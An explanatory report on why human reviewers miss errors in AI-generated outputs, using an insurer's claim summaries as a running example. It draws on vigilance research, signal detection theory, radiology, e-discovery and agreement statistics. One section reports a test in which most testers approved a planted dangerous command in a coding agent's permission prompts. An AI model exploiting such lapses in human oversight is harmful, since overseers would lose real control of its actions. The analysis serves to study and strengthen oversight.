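The risk scores are real model outputs, but the reviewer is simulated. Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to anyone's behaviour, and says that this formula produces the rise and fall in safety. The simulated reviewer also takes no breaks and never recovers. A team that rotated its reviewers or spread the cases over several days might never reach the point where sending more cases does harm. But real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh, so the simulation overstates their accuracy at the start.

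There is some evidence that reviewers tire of the work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers agreed that review drained them more than it did before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not measure whether drained reviewers missed more errors.

If something like Turan's curve holds for the insurer, four people skimming all 1,000 summaries could catch fewer errors than the same four reading a well-chosen 400. The insurer could test this by planting known errors at different points in the reviewers' day and comparing how many they catch early and late. Naito's recommendation to set the weekly cap below the workload at which error rates begin to rise also requires an organisation to measure those rates first.

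## Why experts who do read still miss errors

With ten reviewers instead of four, the insurer could give each of the 1,000 summaries its full 15 minutes. About 20 summaries would still be wrong. If reviewers missed 25% of the errors, as assumed for the insurer, 5 would reach claims handlers, but that rate is probably optimistic. In three recent tests of people checking AI outputs, participants missed 56%, about 67% and 86% of the errors. At 67%, the ten reviewers would let about 13 errors through, roughly as many as four reviewers who opened only 400 summaries and missed 25% of the errors in them.

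### Four ways to miss an error

Attention falls as a task goes on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes how Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his experiments, people watched a plain clock face for two hours and reported whenever the hand made a larger jump than usual. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. If declining attention is the insurer's main problem, misses will cluster late in a reviewer's session, and breaks will help.

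People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in search experiments can rise from 10% to 30 or 40% when researchers make targets rarer and change nothing else. People seem to demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may give up searching sooner. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors when the model makes fewer of them.

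Automation bias is over-reliance on a system's output, which the EU's AI Act warns about. It might lead a reviewer to approve the $4,800 mistake in the model's summary even though they would catch it in a junior colleague's. The bias also includes overlooking problems the system doesn't flag. It should be strongest where the system has usually been right, and weaker when reviewers form their own view before they see the system's answer.

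The writing may also give reviewers too few signs of error. A language model can state a wrong repair estimate as confidently and grammatically as the right one, whereas a person unsure of a figure may hedge or leave a gap. If this is why reviewers miss errors, they will catch implausible ones and miss plausible ones, even when they are rested, errors are common and nobody has told them that a machine wrote the text.

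### Errors with no sentence to check

To notice an omission like the email about takeaway deliveries, a reviewer has to know what the summary should contain, whether from experience, a checklist or reading the whole file.

An important omission is hard to find even for a reviewer who reads the whole file. If the summary uses 20 of the file's 300 claims and only one of the omitted claims matters, the reviewer has to find one claim among 280. That is about as rare as cancer in routine breast screening.

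When a summary leaves out an awkward exclusion to a claim, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. The summary may even read better, because the claim is simpler without it. Automation bias could add to the problem if the reviewer assumes the model included every relevant fact.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

A reviewer's miss rate depends on both sensitivity and criterion, which are separate quantities in signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how suspicious the reviewer must be before flagging an output. An expert with excellent sensitivity can still miss most errors by flagging only outputs that are almost certainly wrong.

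Suppose that each summary arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Among correct summaries, suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among wrong summaries, the curve has the same shape but an average of *d*′. The reviewer flags everything above a criterion *k*, so

miss rate = Φ(*k* − *d*′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*k*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

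Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, for whom the average wrong summary is two standard deviations more suspicious than the average correct one. Suppose also that this reviewer is an ideal observer, who knows the error prevalence *p*, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly, and makes as few mistakes in total as possible. The best criterion is then

*k* = *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′

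When half of the summaries are wrong, the logarithm is zero and *k* is 1. The miss rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. When 2% are wrong, correct summaries outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, *k* rises to 2.95, and the miss rate is Φ(0.95), or 83%. An ideal observer who read all 1,000 of the insurer's summaries would approve about 17 of the 20 wrong ones, even with no loss of skill or attention.

This behaviour is sensible given the assumption about how bad misses and false alarms are. With *k* still at 1, the observer would catch about 17 of the 20 errors but wrongly flag around 155 correct summaries, compared with only about 2 when *k* is 2.95.

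If a miss costs *m* times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion falls by ln(*m*)/*d*′:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Miss rate at 2% prevalence | Wrong summaries approved, out of 20 | Correct summaries flagged, out of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 83% | 17 | 2 |
| 10 times | 42% | 8 | 36 |
| 49 times | 16% | 3 | 155 |

A missed error probably costs the insurer much more than a false alarm. Approving the $4,800 summary puts $3,600 at stake, while a false alarm might take up a quarter of an hour of a second reviewer's time. But the first reviewer may weigh the two mistakes differently, because colleagues complain about a needless flag the same day, while a wrong payment may never be discovered. A company that wants more suspicious reviewers therefore has to ensure that they face little trouble for raising false alarms.

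The same distinction matters for tired reviewers. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes a survey in which the psychologist John Swets examined whether people on a long watch lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to report. The review lists more than ten studies in that survey that found no loss of sensitivity, but five that used a continuous-clock test did find one. *Beyond detection rate* argues that the share of targets people detect cannot settle the question by itself, because it hides changes in their willingness to respond. The insurer would therefore need to record false alarms as well as misses. If correct flags and false alarms both become rarer through the day, reviewers have probably become more reluctant to flag.

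### Cancers hidden in a hospital's workflow

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how rarity affects working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under invented names, into the normal workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists. They added the images slowly enough that only about 1% of the images the specialists read showed cancer, compared with the usual 0.3%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory session of about three hours.

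| | In the clinic | In the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of images with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy images flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the cancers were visible.

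The rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. Poorer discrimination, as well as a stricter criterion, may therefore explain some of the extra misses, but 50 cancers are too few to measure either precisely.

The radiologists were also far less strict than an ideal observer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. At 1% prevalence and the laboratory sensitivity, such an observer would miss about 95% of cancers. People generally shift their criterion less than the formula implies they should, and radiologists presumably consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. The 83% figure for the insurer shows how strong the effect of rarity can be, but it is a poor forecast of what the insurer's reviewers would do.

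The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no patients depending on them. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Still, routine work may have brought distractions that the laboratory did not. An experiment that changed only prevalence would be hard to run, because reproducing 1% prevalence in a laboratory would require thousands of healthy images.

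### When rarity matters less

Laboratory studies provide more evidence, though they are less realistic. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time. Rarity shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, and because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

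The shift was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was there, so people probably learn to expect none. Summaries of performance after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all of that evidence comes from one publication.

The insurer's reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was correct, so the rarity of errors may affect them less than it affects people in many experiments, and it could even have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe classification tasks without feedback in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong figure might start to flag clumsy wording as an error.

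Experts may also resist the tendency to miss rare errors when they know those errors are serious. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, gave ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 lung images each. Harmless air pockets appeared in 40% of the images, possible early cancers in 8% and clear cancers in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the air pockets and 1.5% of the cancers. The novices missed 6.7% of the air pockets and 11.5% of the cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant.

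This finding conflicts with the mammography result less than it seems to. Half of the images contained something to report, so the radiologists weren't reading almost entirely normal images, and the lesions were fairly easy to see. But the finding gives the insurer a reason to tell reviewers which errors cost the most, instead of asking them to look for mistakes in general.

### Planting errors

If rarity makes reviewers less suspicious, one remedy is to plant some errors. Many countries require airports to do something similar. Software adds fake guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was fake. Screeners who miss too many have to take more training.

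Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared on 10% of 250 screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always contained a T and showed students the answer afterwards, they found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed very low.

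The benefit was limited to the type of target researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, which may explain the result. For the insurer, planting wrong repair estimates would probably do little to help reviewers catch omissions. It would have to plant omissions too, which is easy to do by deleting an important sentence from a correct summary.

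In another experiment, where 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, detection of that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other kind rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. The planted targets helped even when the researchers gave no feedback, so they probably helped mainly by making students expect more targets. Feedback seemed to help students detect the less common kind.

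*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) had more discouraging results when it compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements. Replacing the second reader freed enough time to add planted images until 44% of images contained a target, up from 4%. In a task with blurry discs that imitated tumours, people found more real targets than with double reading, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

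Most participants were students without medical training, and double reading is a demanding standard. Still, the result suggests that planted errors work partly by making people flag more of everything. That is a serious problem when a false alarm sends a healthy woman for more tests, but the insurer might gladly accept it if a flag only means that a colleague looks again.

The bigger obstacle for the insurer is the number of errors it would have to plant. In the experiment with a single target, planted screens raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25%, the insurer would have to use about 94 of its four reviewers' 400 weekly checks for planted errors. The reviewers would then open 306 real summaries, of which about 6 would be wrong, instead of 8. If they had been catching half of the errors they saw, they would have to catch 65% to find as many real errors as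 before. That is a gain of 15 percentage points, compared with the students' gain of about 8 points for the commonly planted letter.

Measuring the miss rate takes far fewer planted errors. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, but if they catch 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Planting ten errors a week would produce 100 in ten weeks and take up 2.5 hours of review time each week. The insurer would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before a claims handler pays anyone. Evans and colleagues had to build such a safeguard by hand for their mammograms, and they suggest that hospitals could make the method part of routine quality audits.

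### From images to text

None of these experiments asked people to check prose against a source. A person can find a tumour or a letter T by looking at the image, but the evidence that a repair estimate is wrong is in another document.

The effect of rarity on the criterion should carry over at least in part, because anyone deciding whether to flag something has to trade misses against false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite similar effects in studies of road hazards and blood cells. They also cite a face-matching task, which is closer to the insurer's work because people compare two things and look for a mismatch. In that task, rarity raised misses only when participants received feedback, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect among reviewers who hear little about their mistakes.

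The eye-movement findings probably carry over less well, but they suggest a useful distinction. Becker and colleagues separated misses in which a student never looked at the target from those in which the student looked at it but didn't recognise it. Planted targets reduced the first kind from 17.8% to 12.5% of screens with a target, but did not reliably change the second.

At the insurer, a reviewer who never looks would approve the summary without opening the garage's estimate. This reviewer has almost no sensitivity to the $4,800 mistake, and becoming more suspicious would only make them flag more summaries at random. Another reviewer might open the right page but misread it. If the insurer logs which pages reviewers open, it could plant errors to find out which failure is more common. That would help it decide whether to make sources easier to reach, perhaps with links, or to change how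 reviewers compare them with the summaries.

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest direct test of people checking AI outputs. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect.

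The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a program that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The drop looks like the decline that Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The rarity of dangerous commands could also contribute, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. The test cannot separate these explanations.

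Lack of information is a less likely cause, because the danger was visible in the request itself. The testers were mainly trying to finish a coding task, and permission requests interrupted it, so a reviewer whose whole job is checking might do better. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people might do better when protecting their own files.

Anthropic published the result when it announced that it would make the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the comparison. It reported no false alarm rate for either side of the experiment. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, which may be close to correct if nearly all of the requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit, though they may reject a plan simply because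 they want something different.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though this test gives no evidence that they would do it well.

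### Experts who judged AI ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in a slower task, where people had more reason to think. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and explanation for each quality and rated how far they agreed with it. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

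Participants disagreed with the planted wrong scores 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off, as one would expect if people rely on whether an answer looks plausible.

Rarity does not explain these misses well, because the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores. The results imply a sensitivity of only about 1.1, well below the 2 in the insurer's calculation. With so little ability to tell wrong scores from right ones, even an ideal observer who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would have missed about two thirds of the errors.

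Dong and colleagues note that people often rely too much on automation and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. Their participants were partly protected because they had already written down their own scores. When the AI's score was a planted error, participants revised only 21% of their own scores, and only about one in six of those revisions moved towards the wrong answer. So a reviewer can fail to object to a bad AI judgement without adopting it. The insurer could ask reviewers to note the repair total and the policy dates from the file before they open the summary. This would take extra time but make a mismatch much easier to notice.

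Watching the videos beforehand did not help participants who lacked the relevant knowledge. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI system caught the mistake.

### Editing hospital summaries

If automation bias were the main reason experts miss errors, hiding who or what wrote a text should help. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked ten junior doctors to edit two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's physicians and one by a language model. The doctors did not know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each version.

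Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written them. They judged the physicians' version freer of invented or mistaken content in 26% of 200 comparisons, preferred the model's in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the remaining 64.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the model's versions scored higher for completeness.

The editors did not know who had written each draft, so they were probably not deferring to a machine, unless they recognised the model's style. Time pressure and fluent writing are better explanations. But Small and colleagues collected comparative ratings and did not count errors before and after editing, so the model's drafts may have started with more mistakes, and the editors may have removed the same share from both versions.

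The study also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023. Their input length was so limited that the software had to work from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The study still matters because doctors who had just read the record did not remove the difference in three minutes of editing.

### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on a task closer to the insurer's in their 2025 paper *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave primary care physicians simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics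 reports that all but one of them sent at least one reply with an error.

These physicians had the training to recognise the mistakes, and each draft was short, so their result is more worrying for the insurer than the one from Anthropic's testers, who were busy with something else. But the physicians might have read more carefully if a real patient had been waiting for an answer.

Physicians in real clinics can also ignore a bad draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) describes live trials in which clinicians used only about 12% to 20% of the drafts. Usage reached 35.8% in a follow-up to one trial, after nurses had joined it. Most errors in unused drafts would never reach a patient, however often clinicians miss errors in the drafts they accept.

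Clinicians may leave drafts unused because they prefer to write their own replies, so low use is not evidence that they discard the right ones. But a reviewer who can discard a doubtful draft doesn't have to find its exact mistake. The insurer could likewise let its reviewers send a claims handler the full file whenever a summary seems unreliable.

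## Why reviewers disagree and what their disagreement shows

Except for planted errors, the insurer relies on its reviewers to identify which summaries are wrong, and they may disagree. The records would show that one reviewer flagged a summary and another approved it, but not why.

### Three causes of disagreement

Sometimes reviewers disagree because one of them has missed something. Suppose a reviewer flags the summary that gives the repair estimate as $4,800, and a colleague approves the summary without opening the garage's estimate. The colleague will agree with the flag as soon as someone points out that the garage's figure is $8,400.

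Reviewers can also disagree because the standard is unclear. Another summary leaves out a windscreen claim the customer made four years ago, and the insurer's instructions ask for "relevant earlier claims" without defining "relevant". Both reviewers saw the old claim but interpreted the instructions differently, and each interpretation was reasonable.

Experts may also disagree when both views are defensible. Suppose a summary describes a dented car door as "consistent with the accident", and two reviewers check it against the same photographs. One thinks the description is fair, while the other thinks rust around the dent shows that it is older than the accident. Clearer instructions or more time might not resolve the disagreement.

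| Cause | What happens when the reviewers compare notes | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer missed something | That reviewer changes their verdict on seeing the source | More time, or a second reader |
| The standard is unclear | They cite different readings of the same rule | A clearer rule |
| Both views are defensible | They accept the same facts and rule but still differ | Pass both views to whoever decides the claim |

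The wrong remedy can waste time or do harm. A clearer rule won't help a reviewer who didn't open the estimate. A third reviewer could settle the windscreen dispute, but the same dispute would arise again with the next file. A majority vote on the car door would hide the experts' doubts from the claims handler, who has to decide what to pay.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers independently check all 1,000 summaries. Each flags 10 of the 20 wrong ones and none of the correct ones, and they have 5 flagged summaries in common.

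| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer approves | 5 | 985 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which reviewers give the same verdict. In this example, it is (5 + 985) / 1,000, or 99%, even though each reviewer missed half of the errors.

Most of that agreement would happen by chance. If each reviewer flagged 10 summaries at random, they would both flag a given summary with probability 0.01 × 0.01 and both approve it with probability 0.99 × 0.99, so they would agree on about 98.02% of summaries.

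Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Their kappa happens to be close to their catch rate, but it doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

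### Estimating the errors nobody found

The two reviewers found 15 different errors between them. The insurer can use the overlap between their flags to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The second reviewer caught 5 of the 10 errors that the first reviewer found. If the second reviewer is equally good at catching the rest, their 10 errors are about half of the total. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors and *m* of them coincide, the estimated total is

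*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 10 × 10 / 5 = 20

This suggests that 5 errors remain. With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 4 would give an estimated total of 25 errors, and an overlap of 6 would give about 17.

The more serious problem is that some errors are hard for every reviewer to notice. Suppose that 8 of the 20 wrong summaries leave something out, like the email about takeaway deliveries, and neither reviewer notices any of the omissions. Each still finds 10 errors, but all of them are among the other 12, so both reviewers will find about 8 of the same ones. The estimate falls to 12.5. Since the reviewers have found 12 errors between them, the insurer would conclude that hardly any remain, when 8 do.

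In this case, kappa would rise from 0.49 to about 0.80, because reviewers agree more when they miss the same things. They would look more reliable while together finding fewer errors. Planting some omissions would expose the problem.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer is good at figures and the other at policy wording, few of their flags will overlap even if they have found nearly everything. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so someone needs to confirm the flags before the insurer uses the formula.

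### Lawyers who read the same documents

Lawyers have studied agreement between document reviewers for years. When Verizon was acquiring the telephone company MCI, the US Justice Department requested documents about the deal. It took 225 lawyers about four months to sort 1.6 million items, at a cost of $13.6 million.

In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009) had two teams of five experienced reviewers reread a random 5,000 of the documents about two years later. The new teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, which gives a kappa of only 0.24. One team agreed with the original lawyers on 76% of the documents and the other on 72%. Both figures are lower than the roughly 90% agreement that someone would have reached by marking every document irrelevant, since the original lawyers had marked only about 10% of the sample as relevant.

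The new teams marked 24% and 29% of the documents as relevant, so they probably applied a broader standard. Roitblat and colleagues point out that reviewers can differ because of random lapses, such as those caused by fatigue, or because they disagree about how bad it would be to leave out a relevant document.

These results also show why the overlap estimate needs confirmed flags. The two teams marked 1,209 and 1,438 documents as relevant, with 580 in common, so the formula gives about 3,000 relevant documents out of 5,000. Oot, a senior lawyer at Verizon, then reviewed the 1,487 disputed documents and accepted only about a quarter as relevant. Without the documents he rejected, the estimate falls to a little over 1,000. Even that figure assumes the 580 shared flags were correct, which nobody checked.

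Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, analyse a test that a company ran to choose a document-review provider. Five providers and a law firm judged the same 12,000 or so "families", each an email and its attachments. There was no clear winner, even after the company added a second law firm's judgments. All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the families, judging 9% relevant and 34% not relevant.

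Unanimity is a demanding standard for seven teams. If each team were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all seven would agree on about 48% of families. Pairs of teams agreed on 66% to 85% of families, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.70.

The strictest team marked 23% of families as relevant and the most inclusive marked 54%. The published figures imply that the most inclusive team also marked about 93% of the families the strictest team chose, plus nearly 4,000 others. This fits Barnett and Godjevac's view that relevance is a matter of degree and that each team draws the line in a different place. But the counts would be the same if the strictest team had overlooked thousands of relevant emails.

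### Opinion or error

Someone has to reread the disputed documents to find out which explanation is right. Grossman and Cormack (2011) did this in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* for the 2009 exercise with Enron's emails. They sampled about 620 documents on which a senior lawyer had overruled the first reviewer. One of the two researchers reread each document and judged it clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable.

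They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right on nearly 90% of the documents and clearly wrong on about 5%. Only 5% seemed arguable, though they had expected most to be. In a clear error, one reviewer looking for messages about fantasy football rejected an email that began "You owe $80 for fantasy football." An arguable email joked about "manly Monday night Football" without mentioning a team or a game.

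This is good evidence that many disagreements are plain mistakes, but it probably understates how many are differences of opinion, because the documents came from appeals by the competing teams, who had more reason to appeal obvious mistakes than doubtful calls. Both researchers had taken part in the exercise, Grossman as the senior lawyer for one of the seven requests.

More importantly, they judged each document against guidelines that the senior lawyer had written. An "error" was therefore a departure from that lawyer's standard, and another senior lawyer might have set a different one. This helps reconcile the result with the seven teams' disagreement. The company in that test could have compared the providers with two law firms, but decided that neither firm was accurate enough to serve as the standard.

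Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, also describe a game that separates agreement from accuracy. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and, without a ruler, picked out those that were taller than wide. Every T had a correct answer because its height and width differed by more than 5%.

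Agreement between pairs of players ranged from 12% to 100%. Two players agreed perfectly because both decided that none of the 25 letters were taller than wide, but they were wrong about nine of them. Another two agreed on only 76% of the letters, although each was right about 88%, so they must have made three mistakes each, all on different letters. Measuring the letters they disagreed on with a ruler would have revealed all six mistakes. The same check would have missed the first pair's nine mistakes because those players never disagreed.

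### Experts judging papers and model outputs

Experts in recent studies make harder judgements than whether an email concerns fantasy football. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts appraised each of 24 papers relevant to whether a virus resembling a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. On multiple-choice questions, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.34. Yet at least two of the three experts gave the same answer 92% of the time.

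At least two of the three experts agreed in 92% of cases, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people always agree, and with four options they would do so more than 60% of the time by guessing. Still, all three experts gave different answers in only 26 of 336 cases. Those disputes were about matters such as whether a sample was large enough, and only 4 involved directly opposite conclusions.

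Some of the disagreement came from the questionnaire. When experts could choose several reasons for a verdict, they often chose opposing ones, such as appropriate and inappropriate methodology. The researchers concluded that this type of question had confused them. In written answers about a paper's methods, experts raised different points that did not contradict each other. Two claims reviewers could likewise find different faults in the same summary and both be right, so the insurer should combine their lists of faults before it counts a disagreement.

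In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers rated ten business decisions written by a model. They scored each decision out of 5 on four qualities, such as how well it was justified. The average correlation between two managers' scores was only 0.158.

The managers didn't necessarily have very different opinions. Their average score was 4.58, so most of them liked most of the decisions, and small differences between a 4 and a 5 determined the order. By contrast, three management experts agreed with a kappa of 0.731 when they classified the type of decision and the ambiguities in 15 business scenarios. They were applying definitions rather than giving a general opinion of quality.

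A model acting as judge gave scores that had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average score. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare this with the correlation of 0.158 between individual managers. That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because averaging 16 people's scores removes much of the individual variation. A typical manager's scores would probably have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the others. The model's correlation was still higher than that, but its scores were about a point lower than the managers' on average.

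In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), agreement between reviewers depended heavily on whether they rated whole answers or individual sentences. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by models. They rated each answer as a whole and also rated up to six of its sentences separately. Agreement on whether the medical content was correct rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32.

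Two tax-law experts checked a model's court summaries for Piccioli and colleagues, rating nine qualities of the text on a five-point scale. Their agreement on an index called Gwet's AC2 was never below 0.93. But for the form of the summaries, their kappa was −0.11, slightly worse than chance, although they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

Both figures are correct. The experts gave nearly every summary a 4 or a 5, so their scores were close, but they disagreed about which summaries deserved the 4. AC2 mostly reflects how close the scores were, while kappa reflects how well the experts agreed on which summaries were better. A high AC2 is therefore little reassurance to an insurer that wants to find its few bad summaries.

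### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It would be tempting to conclude that physicians, at 0.90, are more reliable than experts appraising papers, at 0.34, and that managers are worst of all, at 0.158. But these figures come from different formulas, which can give very different results for the same verdicts. Here is what they give for the insurer's two reviewers, who each flagged 10 summaries and had 5 flags in common:

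| Measure | How it treats chance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | Ignores it | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | Estimates it from how often each reviewer flags | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Estimates it from both reviewers' flags together | 0.50 |
| Correlation | Doesn't correct for it, but measures whether verdicts vary together | 0.49 |
| Randolph's kappa | Assumes that every verdict is equally likely | 0.98 |
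| Gwet's AC2 | Assumes little chance agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same | 0.99 |

Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which, unlike the alpha used in the paper appraisal, gives a high score when nearly everything passes. The managers' figure is a correlation of ratings, which is unaffected by any constant gap between raters. If one manager always scored a point lower than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly even though they never gave the same score.

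The same formula can also give different results when the share of wrong summaries changes, even if the reviewers are just as good at catching errors. If 500 of the 1,000 summaries were wrong and each reviewer still independently caught half of the errors, with no false alarms, raw agreement would fall from 99% to 75% and kappa from 0.49 to 0.33.

The choice of cases matters too, since reviewers will agree less on a sample of disputed documents than on a random one. The insurer should therefore publish the four counts in the table of flags and approvals instead of a single index. Anyone could then calculate the measure they prefer and see that the reviewers shared only 5 of their 10 flags.

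### Narrower questions

The clinical results suggest that reviewers should judge facts one at a time and judge relevance in the context of the whole text. A reviewer can judge whether a dose is correct mostly from the sentence that gives it, but judging whether a warning is relevant requires knowing what the patient asked and what else the answer covers.

Agreement on correctness may have risen partly because nearly all of the individual sentences were correct, and Randolph's kappa is higher when reviewers give nearly everything the same verdict. But the narrower question still changed the results in a useful way. The doctors' own answers scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged the individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians had marked the whole answers down for being short.

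Judging six sentences took nearly eight minutes per answer, compared with four minutes for the whole answer. Judging three sentences gave similar overall ratings in about half the time. That is reasonable for someone comparing two models, but not for the insurer, which needs to find the wrong claim in a particular summary. A reviewer who checked 3 of the summary's 20 claims would probably miss the wrong one.

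Narrower questions also do little to help reviewers agree about omissions. Agreement on whether an answer communicated the risks was low both when reviewers rated whole answers and when they rated single sentences. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks, which would tell reviewers what to look for.

### Written standards

Written standards should help most when reviewers have read an instruction differently. The tax-law experts discussed 10 judgments together, annotated another 10 separately, and used their remaining disagreements to finish their written rules. On 20 new judgments, they then chose almost the same legal citations as each other.

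The two experts agreed less on how to divide a judgment into legal issues. One found 47 issues and the other found 37, all of them among those 47. Piccioli and colleagues consider some of this difference unavoidable, because experts can reasonably divide the same judgment more or less finely. They did not test experts without the rules, so it isn't clear how much the rules helped.

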